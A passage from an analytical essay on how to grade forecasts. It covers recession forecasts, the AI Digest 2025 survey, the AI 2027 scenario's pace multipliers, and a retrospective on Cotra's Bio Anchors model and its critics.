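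The opposite problem is that a trivial miss can count as a direction error. Japan's economy shrank by 0.1% in 2014, so a forecast of 0.1% growth would have been wrong about the direction but off by only 0.2 points. A forecast of 4% growth when the outcome is 1% has the right direction but is off by 3 points. An and colleagues note that many of the false alarms were near misses of this kind, with a forecast just below zero and an outcome just above. A grader can publish the size of the error beside the direction, or announce in advance a band around zero, such as half a point either way, in which the direction is too close to call.

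The figure of 5 out of 153 also makes forecasters look worse than they were. Recessions happen in about 12% of years, and twenty months ahead there is rarely enough evidence to raise the chance above 50%. While the chance is below 50%, a forecaster who has to publish a single growth figure, such as a median, should choose one above zero, even if a recession has become much more likely. When the April consensus predicted a recession, one followed in 5 of 13 cases, about three times the usual rate. If forecasters had published a probability of recession each year, a grader could have given them credit for raising it from 12% to 30%. Also, 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, so they were not all separate surprises.

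Forecasters may have revised so slowly because they lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by predicting one correctly. Öller and Barot found that some forecasters in their sample had never published a negative growth figure, although all 13 economies had shrunk at some point. But a fear of announcing bad news can't explain why the consensus also missed booms, and was still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. An and colleagues think the slow revisions are partly due to a lack of information and a human tendency to absorb both good and bad news too gradually.

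### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI forecasts seldom have a dividing line as natural as zero growth, so signed errors are more informative. In the table below, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept 421 respondents, most of whom it had reached through its newsletter and X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey had seven questions besides the four OpenAI risk ratings, and respondents could skip any question. AI Futures Project, which worked on the survey,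 took the median of the respondents' median forecasts.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
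| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

Forecasters got all seven directions right, measured from the starting values. They deserve no credit for this, because all seven values rose and they had predicted a rise in each case.

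### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

The table gives good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI revenue, weaker evidence that they underestimate AI hacking, and no support for the common claim that they underestimate AI in general. Five of the seven errors are negative (underestimates), but a fair coin tossed seven times would land heads at least five times about 23% of the time. The errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath are also so small that their signs mean little, and without them there are three underestimates and two overestimates. The errors are in different units, so a grader can't average them to test for bias.

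Problems with the survey and the benchmarks partly explain the large underestimates. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured 45%. If respondents had forecast the same 27-point rise from 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, with half the error. Many respondents also thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, so their low forecasts were partly about disclosure rather than ability. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also raised the recorded OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing the results, which doubled the error.

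The revenue error is harder to explain away. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, and the median forecast was 3.4 times that figure. The same multiple applied to the corrected $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may account for about 40% of the miss, which leaves more than $8 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 70% to 87% for the other six questions.

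Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that companies were tuning their models to this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the maximum. The AI 2027 scenario was also too high. AI Futures Project reports that it predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit suggests they may have, since it implies a maximum achievable score of about 84%.

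The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% came from pooling two groups of forecasts whose medians erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

Individual records don't fit the slogan either. Cotra, who came third, overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, but greatly underestimated revenue. She points out that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

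These respondents expected faster progress than most people do, so a more typical group might well have underestimated it more. In a study that Epoch AI mentions, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and biology experts underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. Within the survey, however, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though chance could easily explain the difference. If respondents had generally underestimated AI, the group expecting faster progress should have been more accurate.

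## Scale and timing errors

Subtracting the outcome from the forecast is a poor way to measure a scale error in anything that grows exponentially, because a single mistake about the growth rate produces a gap that keeps widening. Suppose a quantity stands at 10, and a forecaster expects it to double every 6 months, but it doubles every 9 months instead. The forecast is about 15 too high after one year, 97 too high after two and 480 too high after three.

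| Time since the forecast | Forecast | Actual | Actual as a share of forecast | Error in doublings | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 25 | 63% | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 160 | 63 | 40% | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 years | 640 | 160 | 25% | −2 | 0.67 |

The ratio of actual to forecast is more informative than the gap, but it also gets worse every year. A grader can remove the effect of time by taking logarithms, which to base 2 simply count doublings. After one year the forecaster expected 2 doublings and got 1.33, so the pace multiplier is 1.33 / 2, or 0.67. It is the same in every later year, and it equals 6/9, the forecast doubling time divided by the actual one. In general:

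pace multiplier = log(actual level / starting level) / log(forecast level / starting level)

A report that something reached "40% of the forecast" means little without the date. If the quantity had reached 40% of the forecast after only one year, the multiplier would have been 0.34.

On a log scale, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor also count equally. A forecast of 20 is off by one doubling whether the outcome is 10 or 40, but in percentages the first outcome is 50% below the forecast and the second is 100% above it. Yearly growth rates should also be compared on a log scale. *METR Time Horizons* converts METR's old doubling time of seven months into growth of about 3.3 times a year and puts the newer rate at 10 times a year. Those rates are 1.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, so progress is a little under twice as fast. Dividing 10 by 3.3 would overstate the speedup as threefold.

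### When a scale error has no matching delay

If growth is steady, the delay is the error in doublings multiplied by the actual doubling time. In the example, the error is 0.67 doublings and the doubling time is 9 months, so the quantity reached the level forecast for the first year 6 months late.

A forecast's error can't be measured as a delay if the quantity stops growing before it reaches the forecast value. If faulty problems capped SWE-bench Verified at about 84%, as OpenAI's audit implied, models could not reach a forecast of 85% through skill alone, and a grader could measure only how far short the scores fell.

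A forecast of a single event has a date but no level. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that this had probably not happened. A grader can't score the event as 60% complete and, until it happens, can't tell whether it is late or will never happen.

The conversion also changes when growth accelerates, because the same scale error then corresponds to a smaller timing error, and even a large scale error can shift the date only slightly. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, an error of one doubling equals 4 months at the start but only 1.8 months by the sixth doubling.

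### Grading AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to make *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, as concrete and quantitative as possible, which made the scenario unusually easy to grade. In February 2026, co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI Futures Project's grades for its 2025 predictions. They checked whether events were roughly following the scenario's detailed trajectory or going in another direction. If events were following it, the two estimated the pace and adjusted their expectations for later years to match.

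They concluded that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One exception was a prediction about the race between companies. The scenario put the leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors thought the real lead was 0 to 2 months.

| Item | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
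|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising during 2025 | Late 2025 close to the level first assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

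Coding time horizons, the other main item, had a multiplier of 0.66 if the grader uses the faulty graph and 1.04 if the grader uses the model.

The headline figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. There were 15 predictions, 7 of them about computing power. When the group averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, it got between 58% and 66%. When it counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. If the seven computing predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

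The group preferred the category figures because it was less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason for someone who wants to know when AI will reach a given ability, but an electricity company planner could reasonably prefer the other weighting. The group published both and put the less flattering one in the headline. Scenario writers could avoid the argument by publishing the weights along with the predictions.

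Taking the arithmetic mean of multipliers can also mislead, because the result depends on whether speeds or times are averaged. Suppose one quantity moves at half the predicted speed and another at double. The mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so events appear to be 25% ahead of schedule. But the first quantity took twice as long as predicted and the second took half as long, so the mean of those times is also 1.25, and events appear to be 25% behind. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in both cases.

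### Two items worked through

The group's starting score for SWE-bench Verified was 72%, so the scenario required a rise of 13 points by mid-2025. The best score rose 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted rise. But *tdko's shortform*, an online comment from August 2025, put the best score at the scenario's publication at about 64%. From there, the best score rose by half of the predicted 21 points. The two starting scores may differ because only one includes models that companies had announced but not released.

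The same miss can also be measured in time. tdko reads the forecast as predicting 85% by the end of August 2025, about five months after publication. AI Benchmark Ticker's *Progress across reasoning, coding, science, and job displacement* lists scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The milestone therefore took roughly twelve months, which gives a multiplier of about 0.4. Both scores are above the 84% that the audit implied, so memorised solutions may have helped, and the true multiplier for skill could be lower.

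OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out on 3 April 2025 and at $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. Mid-June is 2.4 months after publication and early October is 6 months after, so the multiplier is 0.4. Since the grades give only months, it could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. A private company's valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price, so the October date partly reflects when OpenAI chose to do a deal, and investors could have valued it at $500 billion some months earlier.

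### A wrong starting point looks like slow progress

The low grade for AI's speed-up of research has a different cause. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before a METR study found less benefit from AI tools than expected. It then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new figure for the end of the year was about the same as its old figure for the beginning.

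Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario began with AI making researchers 1.3 times as fast and predicted 1.5 by December. The authors later decide that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 in December. The multiplier is 0 if progress is measured from the published starting point, because the speed-up was still 1.3 in December. Using the corrected starting point gives a multiplier of 1, because the speed-up rose by the predicted 0.2.

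The group used the published starting point and called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh. The grade is right for the scenario, which overstated how much AI was helping. But it is a poor guide to future speed, because an error in the starting point doesn't necessarily grow every month.

### The grade rises during 2026

In July 2026 the group raised its overall figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. If the February and July figures are comparable, progress in the first half of 2026 was faster than either, at about 90% of the predicted pace. The nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario at 65% of the predicted pace, and the 15 months to the start of July 2026 covered 11.3 months at 75%, which leaves 5.4 months of the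 scenario for the first half of 2026.

The results may not be fully comparable, because by August the group had dropped old predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, where it had mostly done well. The group had also split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but a grade for the whole scenario should keep them.

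The group's largest error in August was on a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one reader argued that the scenario had been wrong in spirit as well as on the chosen measure. The group conceded in reply that it perhaps should have left the item out of its tracking, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out is right for predicting dates, and would have given a higher pace. But the scenario predicted more public attention, so its grade should include the error.

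### What "five months ahead" measures

In November, in an apparent reversal, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, a result that had been very unlikely under their own model. They relied on a METR report published on 5 November, after METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

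Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to apply the 80% to the logarithm, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. "Five months ahead" means the scenario reaches a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027.

The 75% measures how far AI had moved along the scenario's path since April 2025, averaged over benchmarks, money, computing power and other things. The November figure measures how much AI was speeding up progress at one company at one moment. Progress can be behind the scenario's schedule overall and still be faster at a given moment than the schedule requires, so the grade did not go from 75% to more than 100%. Converting the new figure to the old form would mean dividing the 24 months from April 2025 to April 2027 by the 19 that had passed, which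 gives 1.26, but that multiplier would cover only one quantity.

It is also a quantity that few people can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR measured pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one piece of evidence that METR could share, a plot in which the scores of Anthropic's models, including three that it had not released, begin to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025.

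The evidence for a lasting speedup is weaker without the three unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes much of that jump to a larger or better first stage of training, and suggests that later models might return to a slower pace. A single jump makes every later forecast date earlier by the same amount, while a lasting speedup shifts distant dates more than near ones.

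They don't show how far it extends beyond tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability. That length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario predicts. A scorecard based on Naam's measure would show progress behind the scenario's schedule in the same month that Lifland and colleagues put it ahead.

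### From a pace to an arrival date

AI Futures Project has used its multiplier to predict when its Automated Coder milestone will arrive. The calculation stretches the scenario's remaining time. In years:

arrival = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario starts at 2025.25, and the formula puts the milestone at the beginning of 2027.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
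| 0.58 | Lowest category average, February 2026 | April 2028 |
| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | July update | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the date by eleven months, and the choice of milestone moves it by less. The scenario's superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable than the Automated Coder, appears in March 2027. At a pace of 0.75, that date becomes November instead of August.

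The formula also assumes that the multiplier will stay the same. Progress can still accelerate under this assumption, because the scenario itself speeds up and the formula only stretches its timeline. But the multiplier seems to have been 0.9 in the first half of 2026, above the average of 0.75. If it stayed at 0.9, the Automated Coder would arrive in late May 2027, more than two months sooner than the average implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An average over a period that includes such a change will be out of date.

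Slower growth in computing power and staff is also a reason to expect a slower pace. In the scenario, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. In February AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for this slower growth moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. That adjustment shifts the dates more than the difference between 65% and 75% does.

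Early misses are especially hard to extrapolate. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events had essentially caught up with the scenario's August 2025 predictions by the end of September, and described the delay as "weeks, not months". SWE-bench Verified was an exception, since the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. The delay fits two explanations. If events take six months to cover five months of the scenario, a pace of 0.83, a milestone due in January 2027 would come about four months late. If the scenario started a month too early, the same milestone would come one month late.

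The authors gave the calculation little weight. In August, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it, to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. This caution seems right, because the multiplier shows whether the scenario is still worth following but can't supply a date by itself when equally defensible averages differ by most of a year.

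### Does "right but early" deserve credit?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Readers who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months, or 0.33 to 1 times the predicted pace, would have done fairly well. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, and Todd's own published figures for the end of 2026 were also too low.

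A strict scorecard hides the size of a timing error, which is what most readers want to know. AI Forecast Ledger records a forecast that misses its deadline as missed, however soon the event follows. Suppose that in 2025 one person predicted a milestone for 2027 and another predicted it for 2045, and it arrives in 2029. A grade based only on whether they named the right year would treat them alike. But the first expected a wait of two years and the second a wait of twenty, when the true wait was four. Anyone who relied on the second forecast to prepare would be sixteen years late.

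The argument against giving credit to forecasts that were merely early is that the deadline is often a forecast's main content. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's five-year prediction gave up a profession that was still growing in 2023. Such credit also rewards persistence, because someone who announces every January that human-level AI is two years away will be right eventually and could then claim that the earlier announcements were just early. The ledger's misses include a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A grader who called that "early" before it came true would be making a new forecast.

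The fairest approach is to score a late forecast as a miss and print the delay beside it once the event has happened. Events that happen earlier than forecast should be scored the same way, or forecasters will learn to name dates that are too soon. If a scorecard also awards points for near misses, it needs a limit set in advance. With a limit of twice the predicted wait, the scenario's SWE-bench forecast gets no points, because a milestone due in five months took about twelve. Amodei's forecast about code also gets none, because even the reading that came true took about eighteen months instead of six. With a limit of three times the predicted wait, both get some points.

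A ratio isn't always the best measure of a delay, though. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in about four years and Lifland in about six. By August their medians were 15 and 41 months away. The difference was still a little over two years, but the ratio had grown from about 1.6 to 2.7. When a reader raised a similar point about their forecasts for human-level AI, Lifland replied that forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions despite a ratio of ten. He didn't think the difference was the right measure either, since a year matters more when the event is close.

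Scorers can use the continuous ranked probability score for forecasters who publish a full distribution of dates, with no special rule for timing errors. It gives a better score to forecasts that put most of the probability near the true date, and it penalises a forecast that was two years early as much as an otherwise identical one that was two years late.

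## Mechanism errors

Two forecasters who publish the same probability distribution over dates for human-level AI will get the same score, even if one expects it to come from bigger computers and the other from a new kind of algorithm. A grader has to compare their reasons with events to find out which of them understood what was happening.

A forecaster can be right for the wrong reason, or can miss the outcome because one link in a mostly correct model is faulty. People easily overlook the first kind of error because few investigate a correct forecast. The second kind may lead them to discard a model worth keeping. If the faulty link only needs a new number, the miss is a scale error, and the grader has found its source.

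### What to record in advance

Readers can detect either error only if the forecaster records the causal chain, the value assumed for each link, and some observations to check along the way. The forecaster who expects bigger computers might write that companies will triple their spending on chips every year, that this will pay for larger training runs, and that models will improve at a steady rate as the runs grow. Anyone can check those claims within a year or two, long before human-level AI arrives.

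The most useful observations are those that forecasters with rival accounts predict differently. Here, one is how much a model improves when its developer uses ten times as much computing power. The first forecaster expects the usual gain, while the second expects gains to fade until somebody finds the new algorithm. Rising revenue at AI companies would not help distinguish their accounts, because both forecasters expect it.

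Anthropic included a condition about mechanism in a safety policy that took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. Progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI, not to computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, read the published version as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Stating the two parts separately is useful because someone could accept that the rate of progress had doubled and still reject the second part, although the word "plausibly" makes that part easy to meet.

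### The parameter-replacement test

When a forecast comes from a model, a grader can look for what caused the error by replacing the model's inputs with observed values, as central banks do in their counterfactual reruns. The grader first runs the model with its original inputs to check that it reproduces the published forecast, then lists every input that now has an observed value, along with the source of that value. The grader replaces one input, notes how much of the error disappears, and restores the original before trying the next. Finally, the grader replaces all of them together. Any remaining error must come from inputs nobody has observed, the structure of the model, or chance.

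The share of the error attributed to each input can depend on the order in which the grader corrects them. Suppose a shop expects 100 customers to spend 10 each, for sales of 1,000, and instead gets 200 customers who spend 20 each, for sales of 4,000. Correcting the number of customers first accounts for 1,000 of the 3,000 error, and correcting the spending then accounts for the other 2,000. In the opposite order, spending accounts for 1,000 and customers for 2,000. The shop underestimated both by the same factor, but the input corrected last is assigned twice as much of the error because the two are multiplied together. Averaging over both orders attributes 1,500 to each. The grader could also use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and find that sales were two doublings above the forecast, with each input accounting for one.

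Graders can also blame a model's error on any of its inputs, and the model's author will prefer to blame one that leaves the main idea intact. A grader should therefore replace every input that has an observed value with that value, and publish all the results. Even then, the corrected model may give the right answer only because two wrong links offset each other.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could match people, and how soon companies would have that much. She measured computing power in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced system at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs to train. To estimate the amount needed, she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, called "anchors". Some started from the human brain, and one counted the computation in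 the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOPs.

How fast companies would close the gap depended on their spending, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the gains from all three gives the growth of "effective compute". Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the model was right but that one bad parameter ruined the forecast. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, a successor to Cotra's Bio Anchors, and Crox used data from Epoch AI. Cotra had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, but the observed rate was about 200%, so efficiency tripled every year instead of rising 1.3-fold. She and Davidson were close on spending and the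 price of computing, but did not allow for training runs getting longer. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. At constant growth, this takes 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple, in years. Dividing each yearly multiple for effective compute by its rate of algorithmic progress implies that real computing power grew about 3.6-fold a year, while the forecasters expected 2.8-fold. (They also expected a 3.6-fold yearly increase, but in effective compute.)

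| Inputs replaced with observed values | Effective compute, yearly multiple | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Real computing power only | 4.6 | 18.0 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting both inputs removes 9.9 years. Algorithmic progress accounts for 8.5 years if the grader corrects it first and 6.3 if second, so its share is between 64% and 86%. Measured in logarithms of the growth rate, its share is 77% in either order. By this calculation, Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the largest error among the inputs observed so far.

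But the calculation fails the first step of the test, because 21.6 years from 2020 is about 2042, roughly a decade before Cotra's median. The full model must include something that simple division leaves out, presumably slower growth in later years or the weight on the most demanding anchors. A proper test would require rerunning the model.

### Why the estimate was so low

Cotra wrote down how she arrived at her figure, so readers can trace the error further. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with about 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, which is progress of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this pace to her figure of 30% a year, a halving time of about 32 months.

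If she had used the study's figure unchanged, the growth of effective compute would have been about 4.7-fold and the wait about 18 years instead of 21.6. On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in algorithmic progress, and the study's figure accounts for the rest. Alexander cites later research showing that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, but they still had many left to find at the frontier.

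Cotra made the adjustment because she thought that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, so it would probably overstate progress towards AI that could transform the economy. The benchmark turned out to understate that progress, so the bad parameter contains a small mechanism error, which a grader can see only because she published her reasoning. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

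The observed value is also disputed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, notes that the standard estimate of threefold yearly progress covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. For 2023 to 2025, with later stages included, it estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, with real compute growing as observed, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take about five years. If that rate had held since 2020, AI able to match people in all areas should have arrived in 2025. It didn't, so either the rate was lower in the earlier years or the increase needed was larger than twelve orders of magnitude. A grader who can choose between "observed" values of 3 and 60 can make the same model look too slow or too fast.

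### What Crox changed

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers, and treats this as support for the one-parameter verdict. Crox's analysis is less favourable to that verdict, because he changed two things. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. (These figures differ from Alexander's partly because Crox was describing Davidson's settings and a higher estimate of real compute.) He also cut the effective compute needed to automate the whole economy from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², because he judged that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research.

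| Inputs Crox replaced | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute only | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's central scenario, which also allows for slower growth, puts full automation in 2027 or 2028. His overall figure of 2030 is the mean of that scenario, an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035). The order of the corrections matters here too. Faster growth brings the date forward by five or six years if the grader corrects growth first, but by only three or four if second. In either order, the lower compute requirement brings the date forward at least as much. That correction is also less well supported, because nobody has yet measured how much compute full automation takes, and Crox inferred the requirement from a rough estimate of what AI could do in 2024.

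Bio Anchors has the same gap. Observed values now exist for its growth rates, but none can exist for its anchors until somebody builds the AI in question. There is also no final outcome to compare with the forecast date. Alexander says the forecast was about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The error in the date is therefore still provisional, although the errors in the inputs are established.

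### One bad parameter, or a bad method?

Alexander defends the method on more than its arithmetic. He points out that progress since 2020 came from larger data centres and was smooth enough to measure in effective compute. The strange anchors also did little harm. Removing every anchor except the human brain working on tasks that take hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He admits that this may have been luck.

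A critic who replied to him thought the cancelling made things worse. Nematode worms dominate the evolutionary anchor, and their brains have no obvious bearing on how much computation an AI needs. An economist would soon lose the job if a growth forecast looked sensible only because two absurd predictions offset each other. The critic argued that if a method produces a number like the evolutionary anchor's and its author leaves it in, readers should doubt the other numbers too.

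Removing the anchors answers part of this objection by showing that the nematodes did not cause the late date, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right. The critic also pointed out that rough estimates work when each input is off by a modest factor and the errors are independent. If five inputs are multiplied together and each is off by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the typical combined error is about a factor of 5. If all five err in the same direction, it is a factor of 32. Alexander says that Cotra's smaller errors happened to share the direction of her large one, so they did not offset it.

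A commenter on the retrospective doubted the parameter-replacement test because it holds the other inputs fixed, which a human forecaster may not do. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress and got a date around 2030, the commenter argued, it would have sounded absurd in 2020, and she might have adjusted something else until the answer seemed reasonable, without any intent to deceive. Alexander replied that she had little room to do this, because she knew of only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and her other inputs were roughly correct. The commenter answered that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. That shows a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020, but it is not evidence that she steered away from one. The charge is very hard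 to confirm or refute, because nobody can test how she would have reacted to an earlier date.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Bio Anchors was too late mainly because it left out the help that AI would give to AI research before reaching human level. Davidson added this feedback in 2023, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The omission therefore mattered to the forecast, but it can't explain the error in algorithmic progress, because the threefold rate comes from data that end in 2023, when AI was contributing little to the research. If AI's contribution has grown since then, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, even a version of Bio Anchors with all the right numbers from 2020 would now be falling behind because it leaves out this feedback.

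A wrong parameter explains most of the error in the growth rate, and omitting a feedback pushed the forecast date even later. The central idea, that effective compute drives progress, has held up, but nobody can yet say whether the anchors are correct.

### Grading the critics

The same questions apply to people who said at the time that Bio Anchors was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, people would work hard enough to find a faster one first. He therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because something would replace it.

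Yudkowsky deserves credit for the direction if current forecasts are roughly right, but less for the mechanism. Alexander finds no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described, and thinks deep learning succeeded early. The either-or argument covers that case, but it also covers almost every other way AI could arrive early, so we can learn little from it about causes. If Yudkowsky expected early AI mainly because he expected a new approach, his main reason was wrong even though the direction was right.

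Yudkowsky's supporters can dispute this. The critic who replied to Alexander says the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 are exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky didn't say how large the change had to be, so a grader can't settle the dispute and should leave this part ungraded.

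Yudkowsky later complained about how people used the forecast. He says that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, let a median of 30 years guide its funding, and he doesn't accept a stated 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. Under a probability score, however, a forecast with that 10% scores better than one that ruled out early dates. The 10% is also consistent with Alexander's observation that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

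The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. This does not explain the error, because the price of computing was one of the inputs Cotra got nearly right. He also cautioned in passing that her figure for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. That input turned out to matter most, but he did not say whether her figure was too high or too low.

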